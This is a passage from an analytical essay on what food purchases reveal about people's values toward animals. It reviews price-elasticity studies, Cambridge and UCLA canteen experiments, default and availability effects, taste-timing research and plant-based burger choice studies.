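These models also leave out the choice between meat and other foods, which matters most here. Luke and colleagues assume that a change in meat prices has no effect on purchases of other foods, so their large figure for pork describes people who switch to beef or chicken. A shopper who swaps pork chops for chicken thighs to save money probably eats more animals, because a chicken is much smaller than a pig. We also can't tell from her swap whether she would eat lentils.

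### Rising prices in 2025 and 2026

Americans were forecast to eat slightly more meat in 2026 despite recent price rises, which might seem to suggest that price hardly matters. According to Beef Research's *Today's Beef Consumer*, an industry publication, retail beef averaged $6.94 a pound in the year to mid-July 2025, 5.8 per cent more than a year earlier. Chicken prices rose by 2.9 per cent and pork prices by 1.2 per cent. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecast that the average American would eat 0.3 pounds more beef in 2026 than in 2025 (59.5 in total), 1.2 pounds more pork (50.5) and 0.9 pounds more chicken (103.8), according to Pro Farmer's *Will consumer demand for beef hold up?*. Pork prices kept rising and were 2.3 per cent higher in April 2026 than a year before, according to official figures cited by the American Farm Bureau Federation, while the USDA expected total pork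 use to grow by a little under 1 per cent that year.

With an elasticity of −0.5, a 5.8 per cent price rise should cut beef consumption by 2.9 per cent, or about 1.7 pounds per person, if nothing else changes. But other things did change, and Pro Farmer credits high-protein diets and a more favourable view of animal fat with raising demand.

How the USDA measures consumption also matters. As Luke and colleagues explain, it adds up production, imports and stocks, then subtracts exports and whatever remains in storage. Farmers can't enlarge a herd in a few months, so in the short run a roughly fixed amount of beef reaches the shops and the price adjusts until it sells. Steady consumption at a rising price shows that Americans as a group would now pay more for the same amount of beef. It doesn't show how any one person would respond if beef became more expensive and nothing else changed.

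Green Queen's *Price Hikes Hit Meat & Dairy Purchases Harder Than Plant-Based Food* reports that soaring beef prices in the UK have pushed some consumers towards cheaper proteins such as legumes.

### A price experiment in a Cambridge canteen

An experiment can largely avoid the problem of everything changing at once. *The Steaks Are High* (Garnett, 2020), a doctoral thesis on canteens at the University of Cambridge, describes a college that changed its prices four weeks into the autumn term of 2018. The college cut the price of the vegetarian dish from £2.05 to £1.85 and raised the price of the two meat dishes from £2.52 to £2.72, so meat went from costing 23 per cent more than the vegetarian dish to 47 per cent more. Diners bought 13,840 hot meals over the nine weeks studied.

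After adjusting for the weather, the day of the week and trends over the term, Garnett estimated these shares of meals:

| Dish | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| Vegan | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Fish | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| Meat | 62.7% | 64.4% |

The shares come from separate models, so they don't add up to exactly 100. The vegetarian dish gained 3.2 percentage points, and *Price of change*, the published version of the chapter, leads with that gain. But the share for meat didn't fall. The extra customers seem to have come from the fish and vegan dishes, whose prices had stayed the same. The vegetarian and vegan shares together rose from 27.0 to 28.1 per cent, so the new prices barely changed how many meals contained no meat or fish.

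Even the 3.2-point figure depends on the adjustments. Without them, the vegetarian share was flat and the vegan share rose instead of falling. The college changed its prices only once, halfway through a term, so Garnett couldn't fully separate the effect of the prices from the effects of other changes at that point in the term.

Garnett also tracked individual diners through their university cards, and grouped them by how often they had chosen vegetarian or vegan meals the term before. Among the quarter who had chosen them most often, the chance of choosing the vegetarian dish rose from 29.5 to 43.2 per cent. It didn't change significantly in the other three groups. One explanation is that most diners valued the meat dishes at over 87p more than the vegetarian dish, so the wider price gap didn't change their choice. Another is that they never noticed the change in prices, since they paid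 with a preloaded card. These explanations imply very different things about how much they wanted meat, and we can't tell from sales data which is right.

### Whether cheaper plant-based meat replaces meat

Some advocates expect people to give up meat once plant-based versions cost less. If so, the two should be clear substitutes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Meet the meatless*, tested this with US market data from 2017 to 2020, and their results are the reverse of Tonsor and Bina's for all three of the main meats:

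| How plant-based meat relates to | Beef | Pork | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2017–2020 | Complement | Complement | Substitute |
| Tonsor and Bina, 2022 | Weak substitute (0.03) | Weak substitute (0.13) | Weak complement (−0.03) |

The numbers in the second row are the percentage changes in meat purchases when plant-based meat becomes 1 per cent dearer. They are tiny, partly because plant-based meat made up only 1.4 per cent of spending in the data. The same relationship looks large from the other side. When pork became 1 per cent dearer, purchases of plant-based meat rose by 1.6 per cent. The two effects match once each is multiplied by its product's share of spending:

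0.174 × 0.13 ≈ 0.014 × 1.6

The market is so small that a few promotions or a new product could determine whether an estimate is just above or just below zero. Tonsor and Bina also ran a check with survey data from early 2023, in which people said how many packs of each product they would buy at various prices. The price of plant-based patties had no detectable effect on how much beef, pork or chicken they chose.

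A study can find that two products are complements even if nobody likes them together, because till data record purchases by shop or, at best, by household, rather than by person. For example, a family that buys beef burgers for a barbecue and plant-based ones for a vegetarian cousin will buy more of both in a sunny week.

In *Substitution patterns and price response for plant-based meat alternatives*, Jahn, Guhl and Erhard (2024) asked 1,123 Americans to make hypothetical lunch choices from a beef burger and three plant-based ones, at prices from $7.50 to $12.50. Raising the price of the beef burger had no meaningful effect on how many people chose it (an elasticity of −0.05). Demand for the plant-based burger that most closely imitated beef was more sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −1.4. Making that burger 10 per cent cheaper would raise its sales by about 14 per cent but cut sales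 of the beef burger by only 1.3 per cent. Even this may overestimate the fall in beef sales. Caputo, Lusk and Blaustein-Rejto (2025), in *Plant-Based versus Conventional Meat in Food Away From Home Settings*, point out that the usual models for such experiments assume that all the options are substitutes, so they can't be used to identify complements. Jahn and colleagues relaxed this assumption for the stage at which people said which burgers they would consider, but not for the final choice.

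In these studies, plant-based meat sells better when it is cheaper, but the results differ on whether it displaces any meat. The largest displacement reported is small.

### What a price response shows

Let *t* be the most the shopper would pay, on top of the price of a bean dinner, for the flavour of chicken and a quiet table. Let *a* be the most she would pay to avoid the harm to the bird. Leaving habit and cooking time aside, she buys chicken when

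*t* − *a* > price of chicken dinner − price of bean dinner

If chicken costs £2 more than beans and she buys it, then *t* − *a* is more than £2. If the gap widens to £3 and she switches to beans, then *t* − *a* is between £2 and £3. An observer who watches her through enough price changes can narrow that range to a few pence. The result is the most extra she would pay for chicken over beans, all things considered.

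It still doesn't reveal *a*. A shopper with *t* = £2.50 and *a* = £0 behaves exactly like one with *t* = £7.50 and *a* = £5 at every price, even though the first doesn't care about the bird and the second cares a good deal but loves roast chicken. This is the main reason a weak response to price, such as the diners' in Cambridge, can't show that people put no value on animals.

The rate also doesn't hold beyond the prices she has faced. An observer who has only seen price gaps of 50p to £1 can't tell what she would do at £5, and extending a straight line through the data is a poor way to predict it. Lusk and Tonsor (2016) found that demand for meat becomes less elastic as prices rise, so people who cut back after the first increase may hardly react to the next.

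The same sum of money also means different things to different people. Suppose two shoppers both refuse a pack of higher-welfare chicken at £7.40 and buy the ordinary one at £4. The first has £2 left at the end of the week and couldn't have afforded the extra £3.40. The second has £60 left, spends some of it on wine, and was unwilling to pay the extra for the chicken.

A discount on the better chicken wouldn't distinguish the two shoppers, since either might take it. Giving each of them £3.40 in cash would work better. If the first shopper then buys the better chicken, a lack of money was stopping her. If she spends the cash on heating, she has ranked warmth above the bird's welfare, but almost anyone in her position who cared about birds would do the same, so her choice is weak evidence that she doesn't care. If the second shopper buys more wine, that is stronger evidence of not caring.

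Economists can make a similar split in market data. The elasticities in the first table hold people's buying power constant. The full response to a price rise also includes the effect of the same meat budget buying less:

full response = response at constant buying power − (share of budget × response to a larger budget)

For chicken in 2022, Tonsor and Bina's figures give

−0.04 − (0.46 × 0.73) ≈ −0.38

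Nearly all of the response came from people having less money to spend after the price rise, and hardly any from chicken becoming more expensive relative to other meat. Lusk and Tonsor's finding that people with higher incomes react less to a meat's own price fits this explanation. The −0.38 is therefore mostly a measure of how tight people's budgets were, rather than of how weakly they wanted chicken.

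### What people pay for animals to live better

An observer can learn more about *a* from choices between two packs of chicken than from choices between chicken and beans. The packs taste much the same and take equally long to cook, so most of *t* cancels out, and the buyer is mainly weighing the extra price against the better treatment of the birds.

Luke and colleagues' till data are close to a record of such payments. In the United States, chicken with an organic or "natural" label cost 85 per cent more on average than chicken without one. The premium was 60 per cent for beef and 32 per cent for pork. Even so, labelled chicken rose from 3.7 per cent of chicken purchases in 2009 to 19.4 per cent in 2018, while labelled beef and pork both stayed below 5 per cent.

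Those figures would overstate concern for animals if every labelled pack counted as a payment for welfare. The organic standard requires living conditions that allow animals to behave naturally, but the "natural" label only means minimal processing and no artificial ingredients. People also buy organic meat for their health. But the figures leave out people whose concern led them to buy less meat or none.

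People say they want more than their purchases suggest. Luke and colleagues cite a national survey in which 36 per cent of Americans said they would support a 10 per cent tax on beef for the sake of the environment and animal welfare. The fact that 5 per cent or less of beef carried a label doesn't show that most of these people were insincere, because the label adds 60 per cent to the price, while the tax would add only 10 per cent and would apply to everyone. A woman who thinks her own purchase makes no difference to any cow could sensibly vote for the tax and go on buying ordinary mince.

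People can also understate what they would pay. Beef Research reports that the price Americans say they would pay for steak and ground beef hasn't kept up with shop prices, yet sales have held up. People apparently understate when they want something to be cheap, though they may overstate when they feel they ought to want it. A preference learner that corrected every stated price downwards would therefore underestimate what people will pay for beef.

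Luke and colleagues suggest that people who usually buy labelled meat are committed to it, because a 1 per cent rise in the price of ordinary pork increases purchases of labelled pork by 0.86 per cent, while the same rise in the price of labelled pork increases purchases of ordinary pork by only 0.02 per cent. But their model requires these two effects to match once each is multiplied by the share of spending that goes to the product whose purchases change. Labelled pork's share is tiny, so the gap would appear even if its buyers were not committed. The own-price elasticities for beef suggest the opposite of commitment, since a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases of labelled beef by 1.39 per cent and of ordinary beef by only 0.47 per cent. Many buyers of labelled beef give it up when its price rises, which suggests that they value what the label promises, but only up to a price.

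### Changing which dishes a canteen serves, and where

Convenience is easiest to study in canteens, where somebody else does the cooking. Garnett's thesis covers two kinds of change. The first is availability, the proportion of dishes that are vegetarian. Garnett analysed sales from two colleges where this already varied from day to day. A third college agreed to alternate every fortnight between one and two vegetarian dishes at lunch. The three colleges sold 94,644 meals in total.

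The second change is placement. *Order of meals at the counter* (Garnett, Marteau and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when the vegetarian and meat dishes swapped places on the counter, over 105,143 meals. In one college, where the dishes stood 85 centimetres apart, the order made no significant difference. In another, where they stood 181 centimetres apart, putting the vegetarian dish first raised its sales. To find out whether distance was the reason, the researchers moved the dishes in the second college to within 67 centimetres of each other and repeated the test.

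Researchers have since tested the effect of availability in workplaces. *Impact of increasing the relative availability of meat-free options on food selection* reports a trial in which one staff canteen served more meat-free dishes while others carried on as usual. There was a clear change in what people chose only at the first canteen.

| Change | Vegetarian share before | Vegetarian share after |
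|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 50% of dishes vegetarian, first college | 24.1% | 39.0% |
| The same, second college | 18.4% | 32.9% |
| The same, third college (experiment) | 19.1% | 26.9% |
| More meat-free dishes, workplace canteen | 39.3% | 60.8% |
| Vegetarian dish first, 85 cm apart | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| Vegetarian dish first, 181 cm apart, alternating weekly | 18.2% | 22.8% |
| Vegetarian dish first, 181 cm apart, alternating monthly | 15.6% | 21.8% |
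| Vegetarian dish first, 67 cm apart, alternating weekly | 22.7% | 18.5% |
| Vegetarian dish first, 67 cm apart, alternating monthly | 17.9% | 18.5% |

*The effect of increasing availability of vegetarian meals on their sales in worksite cafeterias* (Becker, Garnett and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and best-designed trial. Six English workplaces, some of them car factories, replaced one meat dish with a vegetarian one, starting in weeks chosen at random. The odds that a customer chose a vegetarian meal rose by 41 per cent. In a canteen where 20 per cent of meals had been vegetarian (odds of 1 to 4), that would bring the share to about 26 per cent. On days when managers followed the instructions, the odds rose by 63 per cent. Revenue and food waste didn't change significantly.

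Availability has a large effect, which researchers have replicated with different people. Placement has a smaller effect that depends on a metre's difference in distance along the counter, and in one version it backfired.

A default goes further than either, because a person gets the default dish without asking. Garnett describes two trials of roughly this kind. In one, the researchers took the meat dishes off the menu and listed them on a board 3.5 metres away. In the other, customers who wanted meat had to ask for it. In both trials, more people chose vegetarian meals.

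### Whether a reversed choice shows no preference

Results like these suggest an argument against inferring people's values from what they eat. If a man eats beef when beef is the default and lentils when lentils are, the argument goes, he has no firm preference between them, so his eating beef doesn't show that he values cows' lives less than his meal.

The argument works only if the options stay the same while something trivial changes, so the availability trials, which produced the biggest effects, can't support it. Becker and colleagues list several ways in which an extra vegetarian dish might work, and the first is that it makes a person's favourite dish of the day more likely to be vegetarian. Someone who prefers mushroom risotto to chicken pie, and chicken pie to vegetable curry, will eat the pie when curry is the only vegetarian dish and the risotto when it is added, even though her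 preferences haven't changed. Jahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated menus from 1,003 people's rankings of burgers. With those rankings held fixed, adding a second plant-based burger to a menu with one raised the combined plant-based share by 42 per cent on average.

Changing the order of dishes or the default keeps the options the same, but the change may not be trivial, because a default may carry information. A diner who finds lentils already on her plate might suppose that the chef is proud of them, or that most people here eat them. If she eats them because of this, she has responded to a reason, and her preference may have been firm given what she knew before. Some evidence counts against this explanation. *Restructuring physical micro-environments to reduce the demand for meat*, a review, includes an experiment with 379 people in which labelling a risotto "Chef's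 recommendation" made no significant difference to how many chose meat. Garnett cites other studies in which "Dish of the day" did no better. But the choices in the risotto experiment were hypothetical, and people are used to ignoring menu labels as advertising, so a default could still work as a recommendation where a label fails.

Choosing a dish other than the default also takes effort. Suppose a diner in a hurry would pay *c* to avoid the effort of noticing the other dish, thinking about it and asking for it, and *d* to have the dish she prefers, whether that is the chicken or the lentils. She takes whichever dish is the default if *d* is less than *c*. If *c* is 50p and she switches dishes when the default changes, her preference is worth less than 50p to her, but she may still have one.

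More importantly, *d* is the difference between two values, *t* − *a* in the terms used above for prices. A diner with *t* = £3.00 and *a* = £2.90 loves chicken and is seriously troubled by how farms treat the birds, but her *d* is only 10p, so a small inconvenience can change what she orders. A diner who finds both dishes dull and never thinks about chickens may also have a *d* of 10p. Indifference and inner conflict can both make people sensitive to defaults, so this sensitivity can't show that a person lacks values on either side.

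The last reply is that a change in a group's meals may come from only a few of its members. When Garnett, Marteau and colleagues put the vegetarian dish first in the college with the long counter, its share rose by 4.6 percentage points in the weekly test. If nobody moved the other way, about 95 in every 100 choices would have been the same in either order. The diners who made those choices may have had very firm preferences.

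In the price experiment, the people who changed their choices were those already inclined to eat vegetarian food. In the availability trials, the change wasn't confined to people who already ate a lot of vegetarian meals. According to the University of Cambridge, doubling the vegetarian share of the menu raised the chance of a vegetarian choice among the least vegetarian quarter of diners from 6.2 to 18.1 per cent in the first college, from 2.3 to 8.2 per cent in the second and from 10.5 to 17.4 per cent in the third. The 12-point rise in the first college could mean that one committed meat eater in eight began eating vegetarian meals regularly, or that all of them chose one about one extra time in eight. Those are very different facts about people, and an average for the whole group doesn't show which is true.

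A canteen with card records could alternate the default meal for the same customers over a term to see whether the default always sways a few of them or occasionally sways all of them. If a tenth of customers always took the default and the rest were never swayed by it, an observer should distrust only that tenth's meals as evidence of their values. If the default swayed every customer a tenth of the time, lapses of attention would be the more likely cause, and most of each person's meals would still be informative.

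The argument supports only a modest conclusion. If a person's choice reverses with the default, neither choice shows that they rank one dish above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave the two dishes unranked. This also applies to encouraging results. If a canteen gets many diners to eat lentils by changing the default, their choice doesn't show that they care about animals.

### Real costs of time and skill

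Moving the beans to eye level or cooking them for her would make bean stew more convenient for the Thursday shopper, but only the cooking would save her much trouble. If moving the beans is enough to change what she buys, she had probably been overlooking them. If she changes only when someone else does the cooking, she either hadn't wanted to spend her evening on it or hadn't known how to cook them.

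Time can go into the same sum as money. If an hour of her evening is worth £10 to her, the full cost of a dinner is

full cost = price of ingredients + £10 × hours of work

If a shopper values her time at £10 an hour, chicken that costs £4 and takes half an hour to cook comes to £9. Dried beans that cost £1 and take an hour of work come to £11, so she has a reason to buy chicken even though the beans cost a quarter as much. An observer can then infer from her choice how much she values a free evening with her family, which may be a value she would stand by on calm reflection. Tinned beans that cost £1.50 and take half an hour come to £6.50. If she knows about them and still buys the chicken, time isn't what keeps her from beans.

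Skill differs from time because most of its cost comes at the start. Three one-hour evenings of practice would cost her £30. That is about 60p a dinner over a year of Thursdays, but on the first Thursday the stew is disappointing and the children complain. She might never start, even if she would later be glad she had learned. An observer who sees only her purchases could easily mistake this for a settled preference for chicken. A few free cooking lessons would be a better test than a discount, because she would keep the skill, while the effect of a discount ends when the price goes back up.

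In a canteen, the kitchen staff do the cooking, so a vegetarian lunch takes diners no more effort than a meat one. Before the Cambridge experiment changed its prices, the vegetarian lunch was also 47p cheaper, yet about 62 per cent of the meals diners bought were meat. Neither cooking time nor price can explain those choices. The menu explains some of them, because it had two meat dishes to one vegetarian dish, which will have raised the share of meat meals.

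Placement needs a different correction, because putting a dish nearest the door makes diners more likely to choose it without changing the dish itself. One correction is to randomize the order of the dishes and average the results. In the college with the long counter, that would give a vegetarian share of about 20.5 per cent, halfway between 18.2 and 22.8. The average gives neither dish an advantage, but it isn't what diners would choose if the dishes had no order, because every counter has a dish that comes first.

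## Interpreting taste, and choices when price, taste and convenience are equal

Of the reasons the Thursday shopper gave the pollster, flavour is the hardest to dismiss as a distortion. Habit or a badly stocked shelf can lead her to buy something she doesn't think is better than the alternatives. But liking a flavour means thinking it better in at least one respect, so her purchases do reflect an evaluation, though it is less clear whether that evaluation has anything to do with chickens.

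### A ranking of flavour over animals, or only a liking

Her purchases can arguably be read as a ranking of what she values. She knows where chicken comes from, and plenty of other dinners taste good, so she gains only the extra pleasure of chicken over the next-best dinner, while the harm falls on the bird. If she makes that choice every week, she seems to put the extra pleasure above the bird.

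This case is stronger for taste than for price or time if we ask, as Arpaly does, what a caring person would do in the same circumstances. A caring shopper with a tight budget and half an hour to cook might well buy the chicken too, but it is harder to say that of one who simply has the same tastes. Someone who could help the birds by giving up a little flavour, and never does, doesn't seem to care about them much.

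Her purchases can be read as showing only a liking, because she enjoys a flavour and a texture, and would enjoy them just as much if they came from a plant. Liking the meat is separate from caring about the bird, and she ranks one above the other only if she compares them. She may never do so, because the bird doesn't come to mind in the shop. Or she may compare them and care a good deal about the bird, but love roast chicken more. In the terms used earlier for prices, *t* can exceed *a* even when *a* is large.

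Even if the woman did weigh flavour against harm, her choice would show only how she compared this much flavour with this much harm. She might refuse veal however good it tasted. So "she ranks flavour over animals" is too broad a claim, whether or not she made that comparison. The purchase shows little more than that she prefers this chicken dinner to that bean dinner, knowing what she knows. To learn more, an observer would need to find out whether she considered the bird at all, and what she would choose if she could have the same flavour without it.

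### When taste enters a choice

Psychologists have studied when different considerations start to affect a choice, using a model in which the chooser adds up evidence moment by moment until the total reaches the threshold for one option. A consideration affects the total only once the chooser starts to weigh it. Suppose that flavour pushes a shopper towards chicken by 2 units every tenth of a second, and concern for the birds pushes her towards beans by 3. If she starts to weigh both at the same time, the total moves towards beans, and she buys them.

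Suppose that flavour enters half a second before the birds do, and that she decides as soon as the total reaches 10 units on either side. Flavour alone brings the total to 10 (5 × 2), so she buys chicken before the birds enter. If she is less hurried and waits for 20 units, the total reaches 10 on the chicken side, then moves towards beans when the birds enter, and reaches 20 on the beans side three seconds later. She gives flavour and the birds the same weights both times, but someone who saw only the hurried purchase would wrongly conclude that flavour matters more to her.

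Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary Self-Control Is Related to the Speed With Which Attributes of Healthfulness*, looked for such a delay with healthiness instead of the birds. They asked 28 students to fast for four hours and rate 160 foods for taste and healthiness. The students then made 280 choices between pairs of foods, mostly by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen towards the one they wanted. They knew they would get one of their choices to eat. The researchers worked out when differences in taste and in healthiness began to bend the cursor's path.

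Taste began to have an effect about 195 milliseconds sooner than healthiness. For 32 per cent of the students, healthiness never had a lasting effect. Students with a longer delay between the two effects chose the healthier food less often when the other one was tastier. The delay accounted for between 13 and 39 per cent of the differences between students, depending on the method. A strong influence stands out from the noise sooner than a weak one, so it can look like an early influence. The 13 per cent figure is safer because it comes from a check designed to remove this problem, but it falls just short of statistical significance.

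Other work supports treating timing and strength separately. In *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions*, Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues found only a modest correlation, in data from four experiments, between how early an attribute affects a choice and how strongly it does. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports that taste began to matter at 899 milliseconds and healthiness at 1,044. In an experiment described in the review *Minding One's Reach (To Eat)*, taste's lead shrank when people saw calorie counts next to the foods.

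A recent brain-recording study of 110 people suggests the opposite. According to WIBC, a US radio station, signals linked to healthiness appeared about 195 milliseconds after people saw a picture of food, and signals linked to how appetising it looked appeared after about 215. The researchers suggest in ScienceAlert that their methods may be more sensitive than earlier ones. Both results could be right, since a person might recognise a food as healthy almost at once but take longer to let that affect her choice.

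None of these experiments measured when concern for animals enters a decision. People can't taste how an animal lived, just as they can't taste healthiness. They have to think of it, so it may well enter late or not at all. Researchers could find out by asking people to rate how each animal had lived and running the same analysis. *Relative social status alters the synchrony of attribute integration in altruistic decisions* applies a similar model to moral choices, in which a person's own gain and someone else's can enter at different times.

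If the shopper does start to consider the birds late in her decision, her quick purchases are weaker evidence that she ranks flavour above them. Sullivan drew a similar conclusion about health after a later study of 79 young adults. "It turns out it's not just a matter of self-control," she says in Duke Today's *When taste and healthfulness compete taste has hidden advantage* (2021).

Reminders also change what people weigh. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, people's taste ratings predicted 72 per cent of their ordinary choices, while their healthiness ratings predicted 53 per cent, barely better than chance. After a cue to think about health, taste ratings predicted 57 per cent and healthiness ratings 59 per cent. It isn't clear whether the cue works by changing the order in which people consider taste and health, and *A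 value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices* describes the evidence as mixed.

Slow processing may not excuse the shopper, for two reasons. First, people look longer at what matters to them, so a consideration may come late because the person doesn't care about it. Second, a delay of a fifth of a second can decide a two-second choice, but she has all week to think about Thursday's dinner, so slow processing isn't the reason if the birds never come to mind in that time.

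Hunger also complicates the interpretation, since she shops on her way home from work. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, tested 70 people twice, once hungry and once after a protein shake. When hungry, people chose tasty foods over healthy ones more often and looked at the tasty foods more. The researchers also estimated how much weight people gave to taste, where 0.5 means that taste and healthiness count equally. The weight was probably between 0.70 and 0.83 after the shake, and between 0.79 and 0.92 without it. Taste therefore counted for more than healthiness in both conditions, and hunger widened the gap. An observer who wants a single weight for taste has to decide whether to rely on the choices people make when hungry or when fed.

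### How labels and beliefs change taste

So far *t*, for the flavour, and *a*, for the bird, have been separate quantities, but what people believe about a food can change how much they say they like it. Jacob Peacock's review for Rethink Priorities, *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023), compares four tastings of plant-based meat with and without labels, run by Sogari, Caputo, Martin and Schouteten and their co-workers. Beyond and Impossible are brands of plant-based burger.

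| Tasting | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sogari 2023, 175 Americans, four burgers | Impossible ranked first, Beyond third | Impossible still first, Beyond last |
| Caputo 2022, 86 Americans, four burgers | Starting point for what people would pay | Impossible up $0.91, Beyond down $0.22, beef down $0.77 |
| Martin 2021, 102 French people, two sausages | −6.2 (−10 is the strongest preference for meat) | −4.3 |
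| Schouteten 2016, 53 people, two burgers | Plant-based 4.7 out of 9, meat 6.5 | Plant-based 4.9, meat 6.7 |

The French result is the clearest. Once tasters saw the packaging, their preference for the meat sausage shrank by about 30 per cent, although neither sausage had changed. In Caputo's small study none of the shifts was statistically significant, and in Schouteten's the labels made no real difference. Sogari's study didn't use the labels a shop would use. It called the Beyond burger "pea protein" and the Impossible burger "animal-like protein", which may be why only the Beyond burger did worse when labelled. Labels can evidently change reported taste, but in these studies the change is modest and can go in either direction.

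What a person cares about may affect the taste as well. In a survey for a doctoral thesis on dining halls at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Malan (2020), in *Swap the Meat, Save the Planet*, asked 96 students who had tried Impossible's plant-based mince whether it was delicious, from 0 (disagree) to 4 (agree). Students who rated climate change as very important averaged 3.55, and the rest averaged 3.06. They may have been generous to a product they approved of, or it may really have tasted better to them. If it did, part of their concern for the climate was showing up as taste. A shopper who feels uneasy about broiler farms could likewise find that chicken has become less nice, and a study that measured her liking and her moral attitude separately would credit the change to liking. (Students who rated animal rights as very important did score the mince slightly higher,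 but the difference wasn't significant.)

Labels affect choices between pictures of food, too. Pechey, Hollands and Marteau (2021), in *Are meat options preferred to comparable vegetarian options?*, showed 540 UK adults pairs of meals and ranked the twelve meals by how often each person picked them. Everyone saw the same pictures, but the descriptions of half the meals implied meat for some participants and a vegetarian dish for others. The same pictures ranked 1.23 places lower with the vegetarian description. Participants were choosing what to eat and could reasonably expect a vegetarian dish to taste different, so the lower ranking isn't purely prejudice against a word.

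Differences in expected taste don't obviously explain who becomes a vegetarian. Querini and Tagliabue (2026), in *Omnivores and Vegetarians Think Alike*, gave 110 people a reaction-time test and found no significant difference between omnivores and vegetarians in how tasty, familiar or expensive they automatically considered plant-based proteins. With so few people, the test could have missed a small difference.

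All this makes it hard to say what "equal taste" would mean. Product developers often use blind panels, and Food System Innovations' *Taste of the Industry 2024* (2024) uses them for burgers, hot dogs, bacon, tenders and nuggets. Peacock objects that nobody eats plant-based meat blind outside a laboratory, and doubts that it has to taste identical to meat. Researchers asked 1,039 Germans how close to meat it should taste, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (not at all like meat). The average answer was 46, but answers varied widely.

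### Hypothetical choices between equal burgers

Suppose someone did make a plant-based burger that matched beef on price, taste and convenience. If these three drivers explained everything, people would have no reason left to choose beef, and with two burgers on the menu about half should pick each. If they also cared even slightly about cattle, nearly all of them should pick the plant-based one. Let *r* be whatever else attracts a person to meat, in the same units as *a*. With price, flavour and effort equal, she chooses beef only when

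*r* > *a*

This would be a much better test of concern for animals than her ordinary purchases, because it removes the large and unknown *t*.

In a review, Peacock looks for evidence of this kind to test the idea that a large majority of today's consumers would replace meat with a plant-based version that was competitive on price, taste and convenience. Peacock calls this the *price, taste and convenience hypothesis* and concludes that it is probably false. The journal *Appetite* has published a revised version of the review, *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Analogues* (Peacock, 2026), and Peacock says the overall conclusion hasn't changed.

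Most of the evidence comes from people imagining a menu. The 2023 version gives these results for equal prices:

| Study | What people read about taste | Chose plant-based or cultivated meat |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsson, Sweden | The plant-based burger is "very meat-like" | 11% |
| Van Loo, United States | Nothing | 19% |
| Tonsor, United States | Nothing | 22% |
| Slade, Canada | All the burgers taste the same | 25% |
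| Van Loo, with extra information | The plant-based burger mimics the taste of meat | 27% |
| Miller, 27 countries | Both taste equally good and are equally nutritious | 41% |

These results are far from what indifference would produce. Van Loo's menu had one beef burger, two plant-based burgers and one made from cultivated meat (animal cells grown without an animal), so people choosing at random would have avoided beef three times out of four. Hypothetical choices probably also overstate how often people choose the alternatives. In one comparison that Peacock cites, 59 per cent of hypothetical meal choices were meat-free, against 36 per cent of meals in sales data.

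But the numbers depend heavily on the question. Miller found that 45 per cent of Swedes preferred the plant-based option, four times the share Carlsson found. Miller's survey made people choose between the two, told them the options were also equally nutritious, and included questions about the environment. Offering more options may lower the share. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Are plant-based foods a threat to the livestock industry?* describes a study that imitated a real market, in which only about 10 per cent chose a plant-based option. The results are good evidence that most people don't currently choose plant-based meat when told it is equal, but poor evidence of exactly how many would.

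### The Thursday burritos at UCLA

Malan's thesis comes closer to a real test. In autumn 2019, one UCLA dining hall added Impossible mince to its menu, every day on a build-your-own line and on Thursdays in a burrito. Nearly all the students had paid for the term's meals in advance, so price was equal, and staff did the cooking. Taste was less equal, because the alternative to the Impossible burrito used cubed steak. The university also ran a climate campaign to promote the new dishes.

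Of the Thursday burritos, 26 per cent were Impossible, 67 per cent steak and 7 per cent vegetable. A year earlier, about 85 per cent were steak and 15 per cent vegetable. Steak's share fell by about a fifth, but the hall sold 24 per cent more of these burritos in total, so the number of steak burritos fell only from an estimated 9,500 to 9,300. The Impossible burrito may have drawn in students who would otherwise have eaten elsewhere, rather than converting steak eaters.

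Across all the hall's dishes, beef's share fell from 35.8 to 32.5 per cent. Peacock estimates a fall of 2.1 to 4.0 percentage points relative to two other dining halls, depending on which is the control. But the hall next door lost over 12,000 meals while the one with the new dishes gained over 16,000, so students had probably moved between them. When Peacock combines all three halls to account for this, the fall in beef shrinks to 0.3 points.

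Peacock counted only beef, so that near-zero effect leaves out any change in other meat and fish. In Malan's figures for the three halls together, all meat and fish fell from about 81.2 to 78.6 per cent of dishes, with poultry making up nearly half of the fall. At the earlier rate, the halls would have served about 8,200 more meat and fish dishes than they did. They served 16,079 Impossible dishes, so roughly half of these may have replaced meat or fish, and the rest vegetarian food. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and students' tastes could have changed over the year for other reasons. Still, anyone interested in the Thursday shopper should count chicken too, since a given weight of chicken takes many more animals than the same weight of beef.

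### What keeps people choosing meat

In each of these studies, most people still chose meat. Their choices could have several explanations, which have different implications for their values.

When Slade told Canadians that all the burgers tasted the same, only 8 per cent believed it. Yet 25 per cent chose the plant-based burger, so at least 17 per cent chose it without believing that it would taste the same. For the people who chose beef and didn't believe the claim, the study hadn't removed the difference in expected taste, so their choice is no better evidence of how they value cattle than an ordinary purchase would be.

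Unfamiliarity is closely related. Malan asked 119 students who hadn't tried the Impossible mince why not. The most common answer, from 39 per cent, was that they weren't familiar with it. Another 29 per cent didn't want to spend a meal on it, and most of those who wrote in their own reason said they preferred animal meat. Only 11 per cent of this group agreed that the mince was delicious, but their average score was 2.06, almost at the midpoint of the scale, so most of them seem to have had no opinion about the taste. Of those who had tried it, 90 per cent agreed that it was delicious and 71 per cent had ordered it more than once.

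Early restaurant sales of plant-based meat suggest that unfamiliarity was not the main obstacle, because sales fell when they should have grown as people got used to the products. At Del Taco, a US fast-food chain, a plant-based taco fell from 6 to 4 per cent of sales in 2019. In one sample of Burger King restaurants, sales of the Impossible burger dropped from 30 a day to 20 in the weeks after its launch. Some of the first buyers must have been curious and stopped buying once they had tried it.

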